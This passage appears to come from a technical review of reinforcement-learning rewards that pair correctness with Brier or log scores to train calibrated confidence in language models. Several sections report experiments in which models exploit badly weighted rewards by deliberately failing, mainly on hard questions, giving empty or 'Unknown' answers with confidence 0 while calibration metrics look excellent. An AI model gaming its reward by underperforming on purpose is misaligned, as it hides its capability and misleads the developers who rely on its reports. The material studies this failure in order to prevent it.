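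The first of these two separate thresholds is the turning point, and the second is the break-even point. If the model can always fail on purpose, the break-even point determines what is optimal. Tan and colleagues note that a model whose best answer succeeds with probability P can reach any success probability p from 0 to P by giving that answer a fraction p/P of the time and gibberish otherwise. Because V is convex, it is highest at one end of this range. The best choice is therefore either full effort or complete failure, and full effort is better only when V(P) is above V(0).

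The turning point describes the effect of small changes in an answer's chance of being correct. It matters during training because the model learns only from responses it samples. Suppose the sampled answers to a question all have chances between 0.4 and 0.6 and come with honest reports. Under the log score with equal weights, the answers more likely to be correct earn a higher reward on average. But if the samples also include gibberish with a report near 0, the gibberish earns a higher average reward than the other answers.

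| λ/k | Brier turning point | Brier break-even | Log turning point | Log break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.018 |

For the Brier score with λ below k, the turning point is (1 − λ/k)/2 and the break-even point is twice that. For the log score, both thresholds shrink quickly as λ/k grows. Honest effort beats certain failure on every question with p of at least 1 percent once λ/k reaches 5.6, and on every question with p of at least 0.1 percent once it reaches 7.9. A ratio of 5.6 still leaves a reasonable incentive for honesty. At that ratio with λ = 1, reporting 0.9 when p = 0.7 lowers the expected reward by about 0.027, compared with 0.04 under the Brier score at k = 1. So the log score's failure at every finite weight is a smaller practical problem than it sounds, and truncating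 the score near 0 can remove it.

Certain failure may also be unavailable. In a multiple-choice test that accepts only the listed options, the model has to pick one of them, and each has some chance of being right. Under the Brier score, an answer with chance p₁ beats one with a lower chance p₂ exactly when

λ/k > 1 − (p₁ + p₂).

On a yes-or-no question, the two chances sum to 1, so any positive weight on correctness is enough to make the likelier answer the better choice. With more options, a positive weight may be too small. Suppose four options have chances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of being right. With equal weights on correctness and the log score, the average rewards for honest reports are −0.27, −0.31, −0.30 and −0.23, so the model does best by choosing the option least likely to be right. Under the Brier score at λ = 1 and k = 2, the first and last options tie for the highest reward.

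### Exams and prediction markets

The problem is much older than language models. Tan and colleagues identify a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill as the closest earlier work. It dealt with exams that ask students for probabilities, including some where students supply the possible answers themselves. A student graded only by a proper score could write an absurd answer and give it a probability of 0. The remedy was to add a constant reward if the right answer is among those the student lists. With one listed answer, that reward is λc. The theorem of Damani and colleagues gives exactly how large λ must be.

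Economists met the same difficulty in prediction markets. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives the examples of a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen, which may encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on whether a product will be released, which may encourage sabotage. A scoring rule is principal-aligned if it doesn't reward the forecaster for undesirable actions, where the principal is whoever pays for the forecasts and cares about the outcome. Shi and colleagues characterize all the proper scoring rules with this property. The principal in this setting makes no choices and only observes what happens and pays, as *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) explains. A program that checks answers and computes rewards does the same.

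For a language model, the developer is the principal, with a utility of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Expected utility is then p, and the undesirable action is giving a worse answer than the model could. A principal-aligned rule must never give an honest model a higher expected reward for a lower p, which is the same condition as before, V′(p) ≥ 0. The reward λc + kS is itself a proper scoring rule, so one can read the 2025 theorem as specifying how much λc must be added to a proper score to make it principal-aligned.

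The two approaches differ when an answer can earn partial credit. Suppose grades are 0, ½ or 1, and the model reports a probability for each grade. Answer A is certain to get ½. Answer B gets 1 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise, so its expected grade is slightly higher. An honest report on A has a perfect Brier score of 0, while an honest report on B averages about −0.5 when the squared errors are summed over the three grades. B earns more in total only if λ is above about 50k. If B's chance of full marks were 0.501, λ would have to exceed about 500k. No finite λ ensures that the answer with the higher expected grade always earns more, because the Brier score rewards predictable grades even when they are low.

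One solution is to ask the model only for its expected grade m and give a reward of 2mu − m², where u is the grade received. The best report is the true expected grade. Reporting it gives an expected reward equal to its square, so a higher expected grade always brings a higher expected reward. When u can only be 0 or 1, this formula is the correctness reward plus the Brier score at λ = k = 1. With partial credit, it equals u² − (m − u)², so the task reward added to the squared-error score has to be the square of the grade, not the grade itself.

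Shi and colleagues show that with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay on the order of n times what an unaligned one would. This result has no direct counterpart in training, where rewards cost no money, but the weight condition does limit how strongly a reward can encourage accurate reports. In an erratum, Shi and colleagues measure a rule's incentive by how much a forecaster can lose by always giving the same dummy report. For the Brier score with weight k, the best dummy report is ½, and it loses at most k/4 compared with honesty. With λ = 1, best effort requires k ≤ 1, so the incentive by this measure can't exceed ¼.

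Later work studies an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result, much as a model gives an answer and a probability. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that an expert with a positive share in the principal's utility has a strict incentive to recommend the best action. The term λc gives the model such a share. Adding too large a score for the prediction can undo this incentive. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) avoids this by assuming that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by at least some known Δ, and keeping the added score below Δ. If Δ were 0.1, that rule would limit the Brier weight k to about 0.1 when λ = 1. The weight condition allows k = 1 and doesn't require a minimum gap between answers, because it uses the shape of the Brier score as well as its size.

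### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns expected reward, but an update rule may optimize something else. For example, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a step Damani and colleagues left out of their own training. The theorem also doesn't cover how fast training approaches the optimum. With V(p) = p², the reward for improving on questions the model almost always gets wrong is close to zero, so progress on them may be slow even though higher accuracy still earns more reward.

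It also assumes that the checker makes no errors. Suppose a checker accepts 90 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. An answer with p = 0.7 then has a 0.645 chance of being accepted, so the model does best to report 0.645 instead of 0.7. Answers that are more likely to be right still earn more as long as the error rates are the same for all answers. If the checker accepts some wrong answers more often than others, the model gains by giving the answer most likely to be accepted. Damani and colleagues found that checking errors could destabilize training on mathematics, and they restricted that training set to problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. For HotpotQA they required an exact match with the answer key. A model trained that way learns to report the chance of matching the key's wording, which may be lower than the chance of being right.

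The comparison between answers assumes that the model can work out p for each of them and report it. Part of the result holds without this assumption. Under the weight condition, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at any given report. But if the reports for different answers have different errors, the answer more likely to be right can have the lower expected reward. With the Brier score and λ = k = 1, the expected reward for reporting q is p² − (q − p)². An answer with p = 0.6 and a report of 0.95 earns 0.24, while an answer with p = 0.5 and a report of 0.5 earns 0.25. The second answer has the higher expected reward until the model learns to lower its confidence in the first.

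## What training runs show when the weights are right and when they are wrong

The weight condition describes the best possible policy, but training may not get close to it. A model could still give up on hard questions when trained with safe weights, or might never learn that failing earns more reward when trained with unsafe ones. Researchers have trained models under both kinds of reward, but the comparisons below used models with at most about 8 billion parameters.

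### Equal weights on correctness and the Brier score

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with λ = k = 1, the largest safe weight on the Brier score. They used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included one, and a third included neither, so low confidence was often justified. For mathematics, they trained on 15,000 problems from Big-Math. They tested each model on similar questions and on several unrelated datasets.

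| Training data | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness + Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Big-Math | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Big-Math | Correctness + Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

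Accuracy on HotpotQA differed by nine questions out of 1,000, which is within sampling error, but the combined reward greatly improved the confidence reports. The model trained only on correctness reported at least 90 percent confidence on almost every question, while the model trained on the combined reward used the whole scale. On unfamiliar datasets, the second model's expected calibration error was still above 0.2, so the improvement in calibration carried over only in part.

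The combined-reward model differed from the correctness-only model in its reward and in having to write an analysis of its own uncertainty before giving a number. Damani and colleagues tested the effect of the analysis separately at test time. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Forbidding the analysis in the combined-reward model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

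An alternative that takes more compute is to leave the answering model unchanged and train a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether its answers are right. This reached an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on other datasets, slightly worse than the combined reward. On mathematics it matched the combined reward's ECE and separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Damani and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, ½ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Accuracy was 62.1 percent, but ECE was 0.31, since this reward trains the model only to judge whether its confidence is above one half.

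The main result holds for other models. With the Allen Institute for AI's open model OLMo-2-7B, the combined reward gave 61.3 percent accuracy and an ECE of 0.09, compared with 61.7 percent and 0.38 for correctness alone. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 61.8 percent with the combined reward and 62.7 percent with correctness alone, and ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. Tan and colleagues used the same reward on the smaller Qwen 2.5 3B. On their mathematics set, BigMath, ECE was 0.02, compared with 0.32 for correctness alone, and accuracy differed by less than a percentage point.

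Despite that very low ECE, the model's average report was 9 points too low on the easiest third of the BigMath questions and 19 points too high on the hardest third. The model only partly separates hard questions from easy ones, so it reports similar probabilities for questions with quite different chances of success, and the errors cancel when all the questions are pooled.

One of Damani and colleagues' runs suggests that not every loss of accuracy is deliberate. They gave a model supervised training on worked examples before applying the combined reward on mathematics. Its accuracy on other datasets was 43.8 percent, compared with 50.9 percent without the supervised training. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8 percent.

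### Training on the score alone

When the reward omits correctness, accuracy collapses as the theory predicts, even if the model already answers well. Damani and colleagues took a model that had reached 63 percent accuracy on HotpotQA through correctness-only training and continued training it on the Brier score alone, applied to the whole response. Accuracy fell to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which earned a perfect Brier score and a perfect ECE. Tan and colleagues got the same result with Qwen 2.5 3B on all four of their datasets, using either the Brier or the log score. Accuracy ended at or below 0.03 percent at every difficulty level in every dataset.

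### The log score at equal weight

With the log score and λ = k = 1, failing earns a higher expected reward only on questions where the chance of a correct answer is below the break-even value of about 0.65.

Damani and colleagues built a toy task in which nearly every question is hard. The model sees between zero and five random draws from five "arms" with unknown probabilities, then predicts which arm will come next. The prompt tells the model that if it is really unsure, it may answer −1, which is not an arm, with confidence 0. After training on 10,000 questions, the model whose reward used the log score answered −1 almost every time and had an accuracy of 0. The model whose reward used the Brier score was right 34.4 percent of the time, with an expected calibration error of 0.02.

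One should expect total failure here. If all sets of arm probabilities are equally likely, even five identical draws raise that arm's chance only to 0.6, which is below break-even, so failing is optimal on every question. Under the same assumption, the best guesser is right about 33 percent of the time, so the Brier-trained model did about as well as the task allows. The test cleanly confirms the theory, but the prompt described the loophole, so the result isn't much evidence about whether a model would find one on its own.

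The log score did no such damage on HotpotQA. Accuracy was 59.5 percent and ECE was 0.07, both slightly worse than with the Brier score, and Damani and colleagues saw no sign of exploitation. But their test might have missed it, because every test question came with both necessary paragraphs, whereas two thirds of the training questions lacked at least one. A model that had learned to give up only when a paragraph was missing would have lost little accuracy on this test.

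### Accuracy by difficulty

Tan and colleagues looked for this kind of selective failure by measuring accuracy separately at each difficulty level. They built their own version of the modified HotpotQA, in which easy questions have both necessary paragraphs, medium questions have one and hard questions have none. They sorted BigMath problems by how often another model solved them, and problems from DeepMath, a harder mathematics set, by their difficulty ratings. None of their runs divided by the group's standard deviation.

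The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen 2.5 3B, with λ = 1 throughout. It includes the log score at two weights, the smaller of which is k = 1/ln 202 ≈ 0.19. The training code converts the model's confidence, a whole number between 0 and 100, into a probability between about 0.005 and 0.995. At the smaller weight, the condition for best effort holds at every report the model can give.

| Dataset and difficulty | Correctness only | Brier, k = 1 | Brier, k = 2 | Log, k = 1 | Log, k = 0.19 |
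|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 93.9 | 95.0 |
| BigMath, medium | 75.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 | 74.3 |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 27.5 | 31.4 |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.3 |
| DeepMath, medium | 39.4 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.6 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 20.2 | 62.7 |
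| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 42.5 | 41.8 | 23.2 | 6.2 | 42.0 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 20.9 |
| HotpotQA | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 65.4 |

The two safe rewards, Brier at k = 1 and log at k = 0.19, stay within about two points of correctness-only training on all four datasets. The unsafe rewards wipe out accuracy on DeepMath, cut it heavily on HotpotQA-Modified, and have little or no effect on the other two. Where they do harm, the log score at k = 1 does at least as much as the Brier score at k = 2, which fits the log score's higher break-even point (0.65 against 0.5).

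On HotpotQA-Modified, the model lost a larger share of its right answers on harder questions. With the Brier score at k = 2, it lost 16 percent of the right answers it could have achieved on easy questions, 45 percent on medium ones and 54 percent on hard ones. The loss on hard questions doesn't stand out in percentage points, because there were few right answers to lose.

A developer could easily have missed this, because overall accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified barely changed in the k = 2 run, from 27.9 percent before reinforcement learning to 28.6 percent after it. Accuracy rose from 44 to 53 percent on easy questions and fell on the others. The confidence measures also looked excellent, with an AUROC of 0.89 and an ECE of 0.04, both better than the 0.75 and 0.06 of the safe k = 1 run. The log score at k = 1 did better still on both measures, but its overall accuracy was 9.5 percent.

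Qwen 3 4B shows the same pattern on HotpotQA-Modified in a milder form, after 200 training steps instead of 500.

| Difficulty | Correctness only | Brier, k = 1 | Brier, k = 2 | Log, k = 1 | Log, k = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.6 | 66.4 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 66.1 |
| Medium | 43.4 | 39.8 | 32.2 | 26.3 | 42.8 |
| Hard | 21.3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 20.9 |

With the log score at k = 1, this model lost under 4 points on easy questions and half of its right answers on hard ones. Damani and colleagues' log-score model also lost about 4 points against correctness-only training, on a test with only easy questions. Their result is therefore compatible with a failure concentrated on hard questions, which their test left out.

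Tan and colleagues also trained Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, on HotpotQA-Modified, and describe the results for the other models as largely in line with their theory. Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath is the exception to the pattern of harm. It did not collapse, scoring 69.1 percent with the Brier score at k = 2 and 78.7 percent with the log score at k = 1, where Qwen 2.5 3B had collapsed. Correctness-only training reached just 45.3 percent in the same set of runs, but Tan and colleagues report that many badly formatted responses affected accuracy there, so the comparison doesn't show that unsafe rewards improve accuracy.

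### Why some models do not exploit the reward

Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when exploitation occurs, but their figures allow a rough check of one explanation, that a model gives up when doing so yields more reward across the whole dataset.

A model that fails every question and reports a probability near 0 earns about 0. With the Brier score at k = 2, a model that tries earns its accuracy minus twice its mean squared error. The last column below gives an estimate of that reward, based on the accuracy and error from the k = 1 run, where the model tries and reports fairly honestly.

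| Model and dataset | Starting accuracy | Accuracy, k = 1 | Accuracy, k = 2 | Estimated k = 2 reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, BigMath | 25.0% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 0.36 |
| Qwen 3 4B, DeepMath | 32.7% | 70.5% | 69.1% | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HotpotQA | 43.6% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HotpotQA-Modified | 27.9% | 41.7% | 28.6% | 0.01 |
| Qwen 3 4B, HotpotQA-Modified | 31.5% | 41.7% | 37.0% | 0.00 |
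| Qwen 2.5 3B, DeepMath | 16.3% | 40.6% | 0.0% | −0.04 |

The results fit the predictions well. Where trying earns clearly more reward than failing, accuracy hardly changes. Where the two earn about the same, the model gives up on some questions, and in the one case where failing earns more overall, it gives up on all of them. Six runs compared after the fact can't establish a cause, but the pattern suggests that the accuracy a model can reach on a dataset matters more than its starting accuracy. The BigMath run started with lower accuracy than the HotpotQA-Modified runs and did not collapse.

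On the hardest third of BigMath, the k = 2 model still earned about −0.10 per question, when it would have earned 0 by failing them all. To gain that reward, it would have to distinguish hard problems from easy ones before answering, and its confidence reports suggest that it does this poorly. Hard questions are much easier to identify on HotpotQA-Modified, because the relevant paragraph is visibly missing. This seems a plausible reason for the difference, but nobody has tested it.

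Exploration is another possible explanation, because some datasets elicit more failing responses for training to reinforce. Tan and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B to judge how often Qwen 3 4B declined to answer. Before training, Qwen declined 27 percent of the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions, so training had many such responses to reinforce. The rate rose to 53 percent with the Brier score at k = 2 and 66 percent with the log score at k = 1, and fell to 6 percent with correctness alone. On DeepMath, Qwen declined only 3 percent of questions before training and under 1 percent after training with either unsafe reward.

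But rarity can't be the whole explanation. When Tan and colleagues trained the same model on DeepMath with only a score as the reward, it went from declining 3 percent of questions to about 99 percent. A few abstentions were enough for the model to learn to abstain when nothing in the reward discouraged it. Exploration probably affects how soon a model finds a loophole, and the size of the gain affects whether exploiting it outweighs the reward for right answers.

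Damani and colleagues believe that exploitation depends on the data and on the size of the model. The evidence on data is now fairly strong, but there is almost none on size, because these experiments never varied size alone. Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 3 4B also differ in prior training, output format and number of training steps. A more capable model might find a loophole sooner, but it would also have fewer questions on which failing earns more reward.

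### Safe weights with a weak incentive

Satisfying the weight condition may not be enough in practice. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to forecast news events, using about 52,000 short-answer questions that a language model wrote from news articles. One question, for example, asked who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a given date. Qwen3-8B gives one answer and a probability for each question. It has no list of options to choose from, and many questions are very hard, so low chances of success are normal.

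They compared three rewards on 207 validation questions. They use "Brier score" for the combined reward of Damani and colleagues with λ = k = 1, which already includes a point for a right answer. The reward they propose adds another point for a right answer, so λ = 2 and k = 1.

| Name used by Chandak and colleagues | λ | k | Result on validation questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | Poor calibration, with a score below that of always reporting 0 |
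| Brier score | 1 | 1 | Accuracy improves, but less than with the sum; about 40% of answers are "Unknown" |
| Accuracy + Brier score | 2 | 1 | Best accuracy, with an equally good Brier score; about 4% of answers are "Unknown" |

The second reward satisfies the weight condition, so an honest guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than "Unknown" with a report of 0. Yet the model answered "Unknown" to two questions in five. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the reward for a correct guess at low confidence is too small to encourage exploration. An honest guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns an average of 0.01 when λ = 1 and 0.11 when λ = 2.

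Misreporting makes the problem worse. When λ = k = 1, a guess has a positive average reward only if its reported probability q is less than twice its actual chance p of being correct. A guess with a 10 percent chance and a report of 30 percent averages −0.03, which is worse than the 0 for saying "Unknown". When λ = 2, the same guess averages 0.07, and guessing at that 10 percent chance is better than saying "Unknown" for any report below about 43 percent. Models usually start out overconfident, so early in training many of their guesses on hard questions would have a negative average reward at λ = 1. The model may learn to stop guessing before it learns to lower its reports. This would explain the result at least as well as weak exploration does, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

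The same effect appears more weakly in Tan and colleagues' results for Qwen 3 4B. The model trained with the safe Brier reward at k = 1 declined to answer 25 percent of hard HotpotQA-Modified questions, compared with 6 percent for the model trained with correctness alone, and its accuracy was about 2 points lower.

Increasing λ, the weight on correctness, may be a remedy with little downside, because the expected penalty for misreporting depends on k and not on λ. Chandak and colleagues doubled λ and found no loss of calibration. They did not try a larger value, and at some point the variation in the correctness reward should obscure the effect of the score.

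## Other reward designs that keep both honesty and effort

So far, the rewards that keep both incentives have added a constant bonus for a right answer to a proper score. A designer can also choose the reward for each outcome directly, giving f(q) for a right answer with reported probability q and g(q) for a wrong one. This makes it easier to see exactly which designs work and to choose among them by how they treat different errors.

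### Choosing the two payments

With the simple pair f(q) = q and g(q) = −q, the model gains its reported probability if its answer is right and loses the same amount if it is wrong. This pair is the linear rule with 1 subtracted from the payment for a wrong answer, so it too pushes reports to 0 or 1.

Tan and colleagues prove that a pair of smooth payments has both incentives, at least weakly, exactly when it meets three conditions:

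- The ratios f′(q)/(q − 1) and g′(q)/q are equal at every q. Call their common value h(q).
- h(q) is never positive.
- f is at least as large as g at the bottom of the range, as q approaches 0.

"Weakly" allows ties, as with the plain correctness reward, where h is 0 everywhere. If h is always negative, the honest report is strictly best and a better answer always earns more.

The first two conditions ensure honesty. They are the slope formulas for a proper score in different notation, with h(q) equal to minus the curvature w(q). The third ensures effort and is the earlier weight condition checked at p = 0.

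For the simple stake, the two ratios are −1/(1 − q) and −1/q, which are equal only at q = ½. We can fix this by keeping f(q) = q and solving g′(q) = −q/(1 − q), which gives g(q) = q + ln(1 − q). The penalty for a wrong answer is now 0.19 at a report of 0.5 and 1.40 at a report of 0.9. The third condition also holds, because f and g are both 0 at q = 0. Tan and colleagues call this reward the Brier-log hybrid and credit it to *BAS* (2026). It behaves like half the equal-weight Brier reward when q is near 0 and like the log score when q is near 1.

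The Brier reward with λ = k = 1 has f(q) = 2q − q² and g(q) = −q². The slopes are 2 − 2q and −2q, so both ratios equal −2. Since f(0) = g(0) = 0, the third condition holds with equality.

Every pair that meets these conditions already belongs to the constant-bonus family, because f(0) − g(0) can be treated as the bonus and what remains is a proper score. The advantage of the conditions is that they make it simple to construct a pair by choosing any non-negative curvature and two starting values with f(0) ≥ g(0), then integrating the slopes.

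### From abstention to probabilities

The same family of rewards also comes from quizzes that let people decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose such a quiz as an alternative to grading on accuracy alone. It states a threshold t and pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering then earns (p − t)/(1 − t) on average, which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the work, suggests thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, for which the formula gives penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (It prints 2 for the middle one, apparently by mistake.)

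A reward with one fixed threshold t can teach a model only one decision, whether to answer or abstain. At t = 0.5, the model should answer if its chance p of being correct is 0.55 or 0.95, and the reward gives it no reason to distinguish the two. The incentive for effort is also uneven. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't increase the reward, because abstaining is still the better choice and its reward is still 0.

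Now suppose the model always gives an answer and a report q, and a program takes the quiz on its behalf at every threshold. The program submits the answer when t is below q and abstains when t is above q. If a(t) is the weight on threshold t, the total payments are:

f(q) = ∫ a(t) dt

g(q) = −∫ a(t) · t/(1 − t) dt

with both integrals running from 0 to q. A report of q = p makes the right choice at every threshold. Any other report makes the wrong choice at the thresholds between q and p, so it earns less if those thresholds have positive weight. A right answer also never earns less than a wrong one at any threshold, so the average keeps the incentive for effort.

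With a(t) = 2(1 − t), the first integral is 2q − q². The factor 1 − t cancels in the second, which leaves −∫ 2t dt = −q². Together they give the Brier reward with equal weights. Setting a(t) = 1 gives the Brier-log hybrid. In general a(t) = (1 − t)w(t), and Tan and colleagues prove that every pair meeting their three conditions arises this way, up to the two starting values.

The effect of weighting every threshold equally therefore depends on how the quiz is scaled. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rescales it to pay 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Relative to abstaining, these payoffs are the original ones multiplied by 2(1 − t). Averaging the rescaled quiz uniformly over all thresholds gives the Brier reward, while averaging the original the same way gives the hybrid,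 which punishes confident errors much more heavily.

### Training on thresholds

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls a model behaviorally calibrated if, for any confidence threshold t the user sets, it gives the most useful response in which it is at least t confident. Wu and colleagues first tried to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to do this directly. For each mathematics problem, they drew a random t between 0 and 1, stated the quiz rules in the prompt and rewarded the model by those rules.

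This failed because, after 60 steps, the model refused about as often at low thresholds as at high ones. It even refused too often at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a noisy optimization problem. One likely contributor is that each response can be scored at only one threshold, while a response with a stated probability can be scored at all of them.

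Despite this failure, models may still be able to use a threshold in the prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 27B without training it to use one. With no threshold in the prompt, the model became more likely to abstain than to answer once its confidence dropped below about 39 percent. When given thresholds, it followed them partially, since a one-point rise in its confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold.

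Wu and colleagues then had the model state a probability and averaged the reward over thresholds. They tried uniform weights, which give the Brier reward, and weights concentrated near 0 and 1, which give a log score cut off at both ends, with a large enough bonus for correctness. The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. Calibration error is measured with a smoothed curve instead of bins. The last column compares the ratio of right to wrong answers when the model may abstain, averaged over thresholds, with the ratio when it answers everything. It is on a log scale, so 0 means abstaining doesn't help.

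| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Gain from abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Correctness only | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Uniform thresholds (Brier) | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Thresholds near 0 and 1 (log) | 36.4% | 0.17 | 0.85 | 1.10 |

Both threshold rewards kept accuracy and greatly improved the reports. The log version gained more from abstaining, but on the easier AIME 2024 problems the Brier version had less than half the log version's calibration error (0.03 against 0.08). These differences may not come from the rewards alone, because Wu and colleagues trained the log version with GRPO and the others with PPO.

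On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the Brier model had a calibration error of 0.46 without further training, compared with 0.82 before it was trained on mathematics. Wu and colleagues point out that this is close to the error of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The error is still large. The model got only 6 percent of the questions right, so always reporting a probability of 0 would have given an error of about 0.06.

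PPO's value model, or critic, can supply probabilities without any change to the reward, because it learns to predict the reward by minimizing squared error. It also can't improve its score by choosing a worse answer. On BeyondAIME its predictions had a calibration error of 0.06, lower than with either threshold reward. It transferred less well to SimpleQA, where the error was 0.67.

### Setting a threshold for abstention

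Sometimes a bad guess does harm even when the model gives it a low probability, so a developer would prefer that the model not answer. Tan and colleagues suggest starting from a reward that encourages both honesty and effort, choosing a threshold t, and subtracting f(t) from the reward for right answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones. Honest reporting is still optimal because the subtracted amounts depend only on whether the answer is right. The expected reward for an honest report then falls as p increases up to t and rises as p increases beyond it.

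With the Brier reward, however, the subtraction puts the boundary for abstaining at 2t, not t. It changes the honest reward from p² to (p − t)². With t = 0.3, an answer with a 0.4 chance of being correct earns 0.01 on average, while "Unknown" with a report of 0 earns 0.09. Answering is better only when the chance is above 0.6. The boundary differs from t because of the gap between the turning point and the break-even point in the constant-bonus analysis.

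A simpler fix is to keep the Brier reward unchanged and give a reward of t² for answering "I don't know" without a probability. An honestly reported answer has an expected reward of p², so answering is better than abstaining only when p exceeds t, and the probabilities reported with answers can still take any value above t. Early in training, while the reports are too high, the model would probably abstain more often than intended.

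### Different penalties for the same misreport

Rewards that share the same best report can carry very different penalties for departing from it. Tan and colleagues call the loss from reporting q instead of p the miscalibration penalty, which equals the area under |x − p|w(x) between q and p. If the curvature w rises with q, the penalty is larger for overstating p by some amount than for understating it by the same amount, and the opposite holds if w falls.

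They arrange rewards along a spectrum on this basis. In Overconfidence-4 the curvature falls in proportion to 1/(1 + 4q), and in Underconfidence-4 it rises in proportion to 1/(1 + 4(1 − q)). A larger number in the name means a steeper change. All the rewards below give an honest model 0 when p = 0 and 1 when p = 1.

| Reward | Loss from reporting 0.9 when p = 0.7 | Loss from reporting 0.5 when p = 0.7 | Honest reward at p = 0.4 |
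|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.34 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.22 |
| Brier, k = 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.16 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | 0.12 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | 0.09 |

A model unsure of its own p should report its average estimate under every strictly proper reward, because the expected reward is linear in p. For example, if p is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8, the best report is 0.7. Tan and colleagues' argument that such a model should lean towards the error with the smaller penalty therefore isn't quite right. Noise in the report itself does create a lean. If reports land 0.1 above or below their center equally often and p = 0.7, the best center is about 0.67 under the hybrid and 0.71 under Overconfidence-4. These shifts are small, so any large bias after training probably has another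 cause, such as training that stopped before the reports reached their optimum.

The next table shows measured overconfidence, which is the average report minus accuracy, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean underconfidence. The first four columns are for Qwen 2.5 3B and the fifth is for Qwen 3 4B. The last column gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on DeepMath.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | HotpotQA-Modified | HotpotQA-Modified (Qwen 3) | DeepMath accuracy |
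|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32 | 57 | 33 | 55 | 38 | 42% |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 18 | 8 | 33 | 23 | 33 | 42% |
| Overconfidence-4 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 21 | 43% |
| Brier, k = 1 | 2 | −1 | 12 | 6 | 15 | 41% |
| Underconfidence-4 | −4 | −4 | 11 | 6 | 16 | 39% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1 | −3 | 11 | 5 | 18 | 26% |

The top two rewards clearly leave models more overconfident than the rest do, but the other rewards mostly don't follow the predicted order. The hybrid should lean furthest towards underconfidence, but it left Qwen 3 more overconfident than the Brier reward did. Overconfidence-1 lies between Overconfidence-4 and Brier on the spectrum, but it left Qwen 2.5 more overconfident than either did on HotpotQA-Modified, at 12 points.

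Even the clear part of the pattern may not be due to asymmetry. Overconfidence-1000 penalizes errors in both directions about ten times less than the Brier reward does over much of the range, so its models may be overconfident because the incentive to correct errors is weak. Testing the effect of asymmetry would require rewards that differ in direction but not in overall strength.

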